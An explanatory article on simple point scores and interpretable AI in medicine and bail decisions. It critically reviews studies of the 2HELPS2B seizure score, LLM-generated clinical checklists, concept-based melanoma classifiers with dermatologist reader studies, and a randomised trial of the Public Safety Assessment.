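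The validation was also limited to patients whose doctors had ordered EEG and continued it for at least 12 hours, so the risks may differ for other patients. The researchers assumed that a marker was absent if the written report didn't mention it.

Many hospitals can't provide continuous EEG. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine recordings from one hospital in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. They set aside 26 that already showed a seizure. None of the 297 recordings that scored 0 were followed by a seizure within 24 hours, compared with 12% of those that scored 1, 37% of those that scored 2, 75% of those that scored 3, and all five that scored 4 or more. The AUC was 0.881, but a cut-off at 2 points, which the researchers recommend for guiding treatment,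 would have missed 26 of the 86 seizures.

The patient's history accounted for much of this result. Of the 86 recordings followed by a seizure, 79 came from patients who had a previous seizure. History alone would have had an AUC of about 0.77, so the EEG markers added about 0.11. The hospital had no continuous EEG to detect silent seizures, and most of the seizures it recorded were convulsive. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so the scores can't have influenced treatment.

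A score validated for one purpose may not suit another. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33 patients who stayed unresponsive after doctors stopped their sedation. Four of the nine who scored at least two points showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. The researchers warn that there were too few cases to establish the score as a predictor of recovery.

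### Whether doctors followed the advice

In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe how three campuses of a Texas hospital system began using the score. From January 2025, the specialists who read EEGs added the total, the seizure risk and the recommended monitoring time to their reports. The researchers compared the four months after this change with the two months before it, without a control group. They analysed patients with totals of 0 to 2, whom they called low-risk, although the 2020 validation classed a total of 2 as high-risk.

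| Total | Average monitoring before | Average monitoring after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction, short of their 30% goal. That figure matches the drop from an average of 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February, the lowest of the four months. Across all the patients in the table, the average fell about 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours.

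Doctors therefore changed their decisions somewhat, but they still monitored patients with no points for 16 hours instead of one. They may have had good reasons. Many of the longest recordings came from cardiac arrest patients, and doctors also use EEG to judge whether these patients will recover. Heavy sedation can affect the EEG too. None of the six markers covers cardiac arrest or sedation.

The study can't establish that shorter monitoring was safe. After the change, 18 adults had a recorded seizure, but none of them were among the 101 patients with totals of 0 to 2. The score predicted that about 17 of those 101 would have one. These patients may have been at lower risk than those in the earlier studies, or EEG readers may have scored a recording more severely when they knew it contained a seizure. Silent seizures could also have gone unnoticed after doctors stopped the EEG.

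None of these studies shows that patients recovered better because their doctors had the score. A randomised trial, like the trial of the bail score, could test that.

### Why six markers can be enough

Five of the six markers earn one point and the other earns two, so 2HELPS2B is close to a simple count. Dawes found that formulas with equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition does. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples. Dawes reports in an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that even random weights beat human judges, as long as each had the right sign.

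Different weights often produce nearly the same ranking, so an engineer who chose the wrong weights in the bridge example would still put the bridges in almost the same order. The weights in that example were 3, 2 and 1. If the three marker scores vary equally and are uncorrelated, the totals from those weights have a correlation of 0.93 with the totals from equal weights. If each pair of markers has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.98.

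Adding up scores works only if a higher score on each marker always favours the same answer. The peer-review markers don't meet that condition, because very high and very low scores both suggested a machine author.

Rudin argues that a noisy problem is likely to have a simple model among its many good ones, and the argument also applies to models other than weighted sums. Researchers call these good models, which predict almost as well as the best one, the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

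Noise in the outcomes can enlarge the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. Suppose half of the patients with the same markers have a seizure and half do not, for reasons nobody has measured. Complicated models tend to fit this noise, so an analyst who tests them on new patients will switch to a simpler family of models. Semenova and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that a larger share of the models in a simpler family come close to its best, because the number of bad models grows much faster than the number of good ones as a family becomes more complex.

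The rest of the argument comes from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). It can be pictured as a map where each point is a model and models that make similar predictions are close together. If the good models fill a wide enough area and simple models are scattered densely across the map, at least one simple model must be among the good ones. The argument assumes that simple models are this dense, which may not hold for a particular problem. Besides noise, well-separated categories also tend to produce a large set of good models, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024).

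Both arguments apply well to seizure prediction. EEG readers had already turned the waves into a table of named findings, and earlier research had linked many of those findings to seizures. The outcome is also noisy, since about half of the patients with three points have a seizure. Someone with only the raw recordings would first have to find good markers, and neither argument covers that step.

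### Letting language models propose the markers

RiskSLIM chooses from variables that people have prepared. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that uses language models to write new rules as well. It produces checklists in which each rule that applies adds one point, and patients whose total reaches a cut-off are classified as high-risk.

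One language-model agent proposes rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without seeing individual records. A conventional program then rejects rules that predict poorly or overlap too much with rules it has already kept. A second agent removes rules that make no clinical sense. A third agent assembles a short checklist, which the program tests on patients set aside for this purpose.

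For people with cystic fibrosis, AgentScore produced a four-rule checklist for the risk of death. Each rule is worth one point, and two or more points mean high risk. Three of the rules use FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets a point if her FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its five-year best, another if it is 50% or less, and another if it is 30% or less. The fourth point is for long treatment with intravenous antibiotics. Because an FEV₁ of 30% or less meets two rules, it is enough on its own to classify a patient as high-risk.

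Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight prediction tasks with American hospital data. Its average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.68 for FasterRisk, a similar method. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and a decision tree 0.73. RiskSLIM could optimise its weights but could use only simple cut-offs on recorded variables, while AgentScore weighted its markers equally. AgentScore's higher average suggests, as Dawes would have expected, that choosing good markers matters more than weighting them precisely. The checks against data were also essential, because a language model's checklists averaged only 0.59 without them.

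In two further tests, AgentScore learned from one group of patients and made predictions for another. It had a higher AUC than two established scores for deaths in intensive care. A checklist learned from British cystic fibrosis patients also did better on Canadian patients than existing criteria for lung transplants. When 18 clinicians compared AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's, they preferred to use AgentScore's in 81% of comparisons. The researchers had told them to assume that both were equally accurate, and nobody used the checklists to treat a patient.

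*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that gives experts a larger part in the process. A language model reads clinical notes, proposes yes/no questions about the patients and answers them for every patient. It keeps the questions that most improve a logistic regression. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result and change the instructions or the data before the next round.

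One team used HACHI to predict which children with head injuries had a brain injury, so that doctors could avoid unnecessary CT scans. The first round produced five questions and an AUC of 0.92. One question asked about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover from the scan itself. The team found that many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. This marker was useless because a doctor deciding whether to order a scan wouldn't yet know the answer. Comparing its scores with human readers' scores wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the marker did measure bleeding in the brain.

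The team removed those children and ran a second round, which had an AUC of 0.90. In that round's model, a normal result on a test of consciousness increased the predicted risk, so they required each weight to have a medically plausible sign. After the third round, they found that the AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other. Giving the campuses equal influence in training raised the lower AUC to 0.80.

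The final model had an overall AUC of 0.91, slightly lower than the first model's. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would have favored the one that relied on scan results. PECARN, a standard rule for deciding which children to scan, had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes, but HACHI had the advantage of being trained on patients from these hospitals.

Expert review did improve accuracy on the second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery. The first questions covered only the patient's health. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 when the team told the language model to consider the type of surgery too and added a clinician's suggestions. More precise wording and a prompt to consider medications brought it to 0.73. Feng and colleagues used only past records for both tasks and say the models need testing on new patients before doctors use them.

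### Comparison recordings instead of named markers

Barnett and colleagues instead built a neural network to help people read EEGs. It compares a new recording with stored examples, called prototypes, and classifies it by how closely it resembles them. The user sees the new recording next to a similar prototype, along with the network's probability for each of the six categories. The network's AUC was equal to or slightly higher than that of an unrestricted model in every category, for example 0.93 against 0.90 for one-sided sharp waves.

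Eight people with medical backgrounds but no specialist EEG training classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Some had the system's help the first time and the others the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Agreement among the users also rose with help, from a kappa of 0.35 to 0.54.

The prototypes may not explain the gain, because the users also saw the network's predictions and no group saw the predictions alone. Users could have achieved much of the gain by copying the most probable answer. The test also used recordings on which experts largely agreed, so it provides little evidence about ambiguous cases.

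A clinician can reject a prototype that looks nothing like the patient's EEG. But the system doesn't show which features made the two similar, so clinicians must infer how much the spacing or height of the waves counted, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. A clinician who thinks the network got the spacing wrong has no marker score to correct.

Clinicians could use the two designs together. Two of the network's categories are the one-sided patterns that add a point in 2HELPS2B, so the network could suggest that marker score and show a similar recording as evidence. The clinician could then accept or change the score before adding up the total.

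## Melanoma: explanations in dermatologists' own criteria

Dermatologists also use point scores to decide whether a dark spot on the skin is a melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They examine the spot through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reduces reflections and shows colours and structures beneath the surface. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cite a meta-analysis in which experienced dermatologists with a dermatoscope detected 86% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81% of other lesions. For inexperienced dermatologists, the figures were 78% and 70%.

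Both groups describe lesions with the same named criteria, so they should find it easy to check an AI system that explains its diagnoses in those terms. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built such a system and tested it with dermatologists in two studies. In the first, the system derived its diagnosis from the criteria, while in the second it showed the criteria next to a diagnosis it had reached separately.

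### Two checklists

*Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* reports that Stolz and colleagues devised the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, and Argenziano and colleagues the seven-point checklist, to tell melanomas from nevi. The ABCD rule multiplies four counts by fixed weights and adds the results.

| Item | What the dermatologist counts | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
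| Asymmetry | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which the halves differ | 0–2 | 1.3 |
| Border | Eighths of the edge where the pigment stops abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 |
| Colour | White, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 |
| Dermoscopic structures | Pigment network, structureless areas, branched streaks, dots, globules | 1–5 | 0.5 |

A total below 4.75 suggests a nevus, and a total above 5.45 suggests a melanoma. A lesion with a total in between is suspicious, and the doctor should remove it or watch it closely.

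Suppose a lesion is asymmetrical across both axes, has an abrupt edge in three of the eight segments, and shows four colours and three structures. Its total score is 2.6 + 0.3 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.4, which suggests melanoma. If a colleague sees asymmetry across only one axis, the total drops to 5.1 and the lesion is only suspicious. Some data support the heavy weight on asymmetry. In Stolz and colleagues' study, 96% of melanomas were asymmetrical across both axes, compared with 24% of benign lesions, according to *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*.

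The seven-point checklist gives two points for each of three major criteria and one point for each of four minor ones. The usual threshold for melanoma is three points, so a lesion must meet at least two criteria to reach it.

### How far specialists agree

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists looked for such criteria in 200 images, half of them melanomas. The table lists the seven checklist items, each with the kappa for the closest criterion the dermatologists rated.

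| Criterion | Points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 | 0.35 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 2 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 0.45 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | 0.37 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 0.38 |
| Signs that part of the lesion has regressed | 1 | 0.47 |

None of these reaches 0.5, and the criteria worth two points are no more reliable than the others. Across everything the dermatologists rated, kappa ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. They agreed moderately on whether a lesion's structure was asymmetrical at all (0.49) but less on whether it was asymmetrical across zero, one or two axes (0.36). The ABCD rule counts axes, the less reliable measure, and gives asymmetry the largest weight.

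Doctors may agree more on the overall judgement than on individual criteria. In *Melanoma Detection by Non-Specialists*, an expert and a non-specialist examined lesions with the naked eye. Their kappa was 0.65 for whether a lesion was clinically significant and 0.50 to 0.59 for asymmetry, border and colour. The comparison is slightly biased against the criteria, because agreement on them was measured only for lesions that both observers had already called significant. Such lesions resemble one another more, which tends to lower kappa.

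Dawes trusted experts to code the facts, but in dermoscopy their coding is unreliable, and a fixed rule for combining the criteria doesn't always help. Pham and colleagues describe a test in which 175 readers assessed lesions on palms and soles no better with a checklist than with their unaided impression of the pattern.

The usual criteria also miss some melanomas. Pham and colleagues cite a study of melanomas that doctors found while photographing suspicious moles repeatedly. In 59% of these melanomas, none of the usual criteria had appeared, and doctors recognised the cancer only by comparing the new image with an older one. A classifier that scores the usual criteria in a single image would have no basis for detecting these melanomas.

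### A diagnosis computed from the criteria

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) compiled ten melanoma criteria and eight nevus criteria from earlier methods. The melanoma criteria include grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi, all with a biopsy result. For each image, they chose the criteria that applied and outlined where each one appeared.

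The network learned to predict the criteria. Its training loss also penalised it when the image regions that most influenced a prediction didn't overlap with the dermatologists' outlines. On a new image, the system names each criterion it finds, calls the evidence "strong" or "some", and draws a polygon around the most influential region. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because these hid the lesion.

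The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria. The criteria form a true marker layer, and the rule is simple enough for a dermatologist to apply in her head. If the system has found only grey patterns and white lines, and she decides that the white lines are a reflection, she knows the diagnosis should change to nevus.

That works only for melanomas. The rule doesn't count the nevus criteria shown on the screen, so the system diagnoses a nevus because it found fewer than two melanoma criteria. The most common nevus criterion was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma. A doctor can't check that against the image without already knowing the diagnosis.

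Chanda and colleagues told the annotators each lesion's diagnosis and asked them to explain it, so the annotators may have looked harder for melanoma criteria in melanomas. A network trained on their labels could learn to predict grey patterns whenever a lesion looks generally malignant, which would be a form of leakage.

The marker layer did not visibly reduce accuracy. The system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi classified correctly) of 81%, compared with 80% for an unrestricted network of the same type. Chanda and colleagues conclude that this refutes the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. But they tested only 200 lesions, so each figure could be off by about five points in either direction, and a modest loss of accuracy remains possible.

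They also report "strong alignment" between the system's explanations and those of clinicians. They measure it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of criteria that two lists share, divided by the total length of both lists. If a doctor names three criteria and the system names two, with one in common, the coefficient is 2/5 = 0.4. The average was 0.27 between clinicians and the system and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Agreement was therefore low in both cases, and the system agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another.

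### The first reader study: more trust, similar accuracy

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, judged the same lesions in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Each clinician's set contained 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeated image. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its criteria in the third. Chanda and colleagues didn't tell them that the lesions were the same in each round.

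| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy considerably. Adding the criteria raised it by less than a percentage point more, which could easily be chance. With the criteria, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the system's diagnoses rose by 18%.

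Accuracy may have hardly changed because clinicians agreed more often with the system's wrong diagnoses as well as its correct ones. The system was right about 81% of the time, so by a rough calculation their agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from 80% to 82%. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 68%. This second increase is too uncertain to establish that the criteria caused overreliance, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians catch the system's mistakes. Clinicians would have scored about 81% if they had copied every diagnosis, compared with the 73% they achieved with the criteria.

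The wording about strong or weak evidence made no difference to trust either. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians' trust in the system averaged 6.95 when it reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it didn't. They trusted it more when its melanoma criteria overlapped with those they had chosen in the first round, though the correlation was only 0.23.

### The eye-tracking study: criteria beside the diagnosis

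The second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), uses a revised system. The first version could learn only from annotated images, and the researchers considered its accuracy on new images too limited. The new network has one output for the diagnosis and another for the criteria, so it can also learn from images that have a diagnosis but no annotations. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, compared with 83.6% for an unrestricted network. On images from a clinic left out of training, both networks scored about 77%.

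This version has no marker layer. Its two outputs, the criteria and the diagnosis, share most of the network and will usually match, but they can disagree. A dermatologist who rejects every criterion on the screen therefore can't conclude that the diagnosis should change. The same was true of the network that Koh and colleagues trained with markers as a side task.

The study included 76 dermatologists, each of whom diagnosed 16 lesions, eight of them melanomas. In the first phase they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the second they also saw its criteria. Webcam software tracked the eyes of 51 of them, and the other 25 wore an eye-tracking device. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% in the first phase to 82.7% in the second. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

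A gain of 2.8 points on 16 lesions is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues found the gain statistically significant overall and in the webcam group, but not in the smaller device group, where the rise was from 84.0% to 86.3%. They suggest that the criteria helped this time because the system showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the first version had also shown doubtful ones. Participants also had less to do, since they did not have to rate their confidence and trust.

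The order of the phases is another possible explanation. Every dermatologist saw the criteria second, on the same 16 lesions in the same sequence, after an average gap of three weeks. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, citing research on radiology. That addresses memory of particular lesions but not practice. By the second phase, the dermatologists had already used the system once and may have learned when to trust it, or may just have been more careful. Barnett and colleagues avoided this problem in their EEG study by varying which session came with help. Without such a design, we can't tell how much of the 2.8 points came from the criteria.

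The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the criteria, and those who rarely practised it became less accurate. In the 2025 study, the gain was unrelated to years of experience. The difference may come from the measures, since a dermatologist can work for 20 years without using a dermatoscope much. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a third pattern with a breast ultrasound system that shows similar past cases. Junior radiologists tended to do better with it, while senior ones became more confident.

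The eye tracking recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point.

| Average fixations per lesion | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the system, with or without the criteria. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. The criteria added two or three fixations per lesion, which is less than a second at the average of 0.3 seconds each, and some of that time must have been spent reading the extra text. So the criteria didn't save the dermatologists any effort, and they probably didn't check each criterion closely against the image. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations both with and without the criteria.

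### A system that diagnoses from a written list

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, designed a system to let dermatologists correct a criterion and receive a new diagnosis, which neither of the studies above allowed. First, a vision-language model trained on paired images and text converts the lesion image and a phrase such as "blue-white veil" into lists of numbers. The similarity between the two lists is the marker score. The system then puts the criteria that score above a threshold into a prompt as plain text, and a language model that does not receive the image chooses between melanoma and nevus. A doctor corrects the system by editing the text.

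The preprint, *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024), gives balanced accuracy on three public image collections.

| | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained concept bottleneck model | 70.1% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Two-step system, best without examples | 83.4% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Two-step system, with examples in the prompt | 85.1% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

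Patrício and colleagues conclude that their system beats the trained model without needing training. On Derm7pt it may not, because the trained model found 69.3% of the melanomas and cleared 89.5% of the nevi, which averages 79.4%, not 77.6%. On HAM10000 they used the same training and test split as the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, whose system reached 81%. Expert annotations therefore seem to have added about five points.

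The examples in the prompt weaken the marker layer because they give the language model information from the new lesion's image that bypasses its criteria. The system picks past lesions whose images resemble the new one and lists their criteria and diagnoses. If the closest match was a melanoma, the model receives that diagnosis even when none of the new lesion's criteria suggest melanoma. A doctor who edits the criteria does not remove this information.

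Patrício and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing all the predicted criteria with the recorded ones. They used a weaker vision-language model for this test, so there were more errors to correct.

| Language model | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama3, before | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| MMed-Llama3, after | 75.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Mistral, before | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
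| Mistral, after | 73.4% | 72.6% | 58.0% |

The recorded criteria came from each collection's own annotations and the predicted ones from a different list, and this difference may explain part of the gain. For HAM10000, the recorded criteria presumably came from Chanda and colleagues' annotators, who knew the diagnoses.

Given the same recorded criteria, Mistral reached only 58% on HAM10000, while MMed-Llama3 reached 80%. The whole difference comes from the second step, in which the language model uses the criteria to make a diagnosis, and a dermatologist can't inspect that step. Unlike the ABCD rule, a language model has no explicit weight for each criterion, so she can correct its inputs but can't tell how much each one matters.

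### Other kinds of medical image

Few researchers have tested explanations on the people meant to use them. Pham and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to images of skin cancer. Three of those studies measured any effect on human performance or confidence. For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues searched all of medical imaging and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

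Thirty-seven of the studies used heat maps or similar methods. Clinicians often said they liked them, but the better studies found little effect on decisions. Among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

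Only six studies evaluated explanations based on named concepts, and Ud Din and colleagues call the results promising. The largest study used a concept bottleneck model, and 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged its explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases. However, the study measured usefulness mainly by asking the clinicians.

Three studies of prostate MRI come closest to a direct comparison. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps as hard to understand and clinically useless, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that such explanations did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists understood and trusted interactive explanations based on concepts, and with them scored lesions more accurately on the standard scale for prostate MRI.

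The third study was small, and its design differed from the other two. Its method measures how strongly a chosen concept influences an already trained network, so the radiologists saw an unrestricted model described in their own vocabulary. The result supports explaining a prediction in clinical terms, as the 2025 melanoma system does, but it is not evidence for or against calculating the prediction from those terms.

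Familiar terms can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept errors. In one, with six clinicians, showing scores for named attributes and examples of similar cases raised their confidence in the system's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. Two studies reported safer decisions, both with explanations designed to make clinicians hesitate. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for the clinician to compare.

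## Bail hearings: a nine-factor risk score in a randomised trial

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person can go home until the case is over, and on what conditions. The judge estimates whether the person would miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. Many courts give judges a point score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), to help with this estimate. The PSA's calculation is as open as that of 2HELPS2B, and researchers have tested the score in a randomised trial with real cases.

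### Nine factors, three scores and a recommendation

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, and an organisation called APPR helps courts use it. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers searched about 750,000 past cases for the facts that best predicted missed hearings and new arrests. They chose nine factors, which serve as the PSA's markers. Age is the only personal characteristic among them, and race and gender are not used. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points. Misdemeanour and felony convictions are separate factors but share a row here.

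| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past conviction, misdemeanour or felony | 1 | 1 (2 if both kinds) | 1 |
| Past violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
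| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals become scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. A total of 4 or more in the last column produces a violence flag.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-hearing points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the points appear to be rounded results of a logistic regression. RiskSLIM was designed to avoid this shortcut.

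The PSA doesn't include a recommendation, so each area writes its own rule for using the scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the trial took place, the rule recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or 6, if the violence flag was present, if the person faced one of several serious violent charges, or if they had been extradited. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that requires no payment.

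Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a hearing last year. He gets 4 points on the missed-hearing scale, which convert to a score of 4, and 7 points on the new-arrest scale, which convert to a score of 5. The recommendation is cash bail. If his lawyer shows that the court had already dismissed the other charge, his new-arrest points fall to 4 and that score falls to 3, and the recommendation changes to a signature bond.

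The lawyer can make this check because APPR (2022) requires every report to list the person's result on each factor. The same rules forbid court staff from adding up the points by hand, since people make arithmetic mistakes.

### A trial run by the last digit

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and a single judge heard the cases. Court staff calculated the PSA for everyone, but the judge received a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout gave the three scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group.

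In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

The available results cover 1,891 people whose cases began in the trial's first 12 months, each followed for a year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

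| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when it was a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The rise in agreement is nearly three times its standard error, so the printout probably affected some decisions. It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, so its main effect must have been on which defendants got it. Even with the printout, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. Clinicians in the first melanoma study deferred much more, agreeing with about two thirds of their system's wrong diagnoses.

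### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error to find out whether the changed decisions were better. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses a hearing or gets arrested. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended their hearings and not been arrested if released on a signature bond.

Nobody can observe a false positive directly. A person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing, and a person who pays bail may behave differently because money is at stake. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives a similar example from lending. The lender finds out who was right when a loan officer approves an applicant whom a model would have rejected, but not when the officer rejects an applicant whom the model would have approved, because there is no repayment record.

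Researchers can't safely fill the gap with the records of people who had the same nine factors but got signature bonds. The judge may have set bail because of something else in the police officer's account, such as a threat to a witness, so the two groups may differ.

Randomisation avoids this problem when the aim is only to compare the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, as Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests show.

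| Share of each group | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Because the last digit decided who was in which group, both groups should contain the same share of people who would avoid arrest on a signature bond. Some of these people got a signature bond and appear in the second row. The rest got cash bail unnecessarily and are somewhere in the third row. The two parts add up to the same total in both groups, so if the first part is 0.7 points larger with the PSA, the second must be 0.7 points smaller. In symbols, where FP is the share of false positives and TN the share of people who got a signature bond and avoided arrest,

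FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with).

We can estimate the difference between the groups in how many people got cash bail unnecessarily, though we don't know the number in either group. The false negative rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with the PSA and the false positive rate was 0.7 points lower, so the overall error rate was about 1.7 points lower.

By a rough calculation, chance alone could move that figure by about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between cases, and found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the PSA made the judge more accurate, though a gain of a few points remains possible.

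The comparison also assumes that reading one printout didn't affect the judge's decisions in other cases. A judge who reads hundreds of printouts might learn to weigh the facts as the PSA does and do so in the odd-numbered cases too, which would hide a benefit. The researchers used only each person's first case to limit such effects, and an earlier check found no sign of them.

### The score without the judge

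No group in the trial had its bail decided by the PSA alone. Researchers know what the PSA would have recommended in every case, but when it recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, they can't observe what would have happened under the signature bond. There were 89 such cases without the PSA and 70 with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results, assuming at one end that all of these people would have been arrested and at the other that none would.

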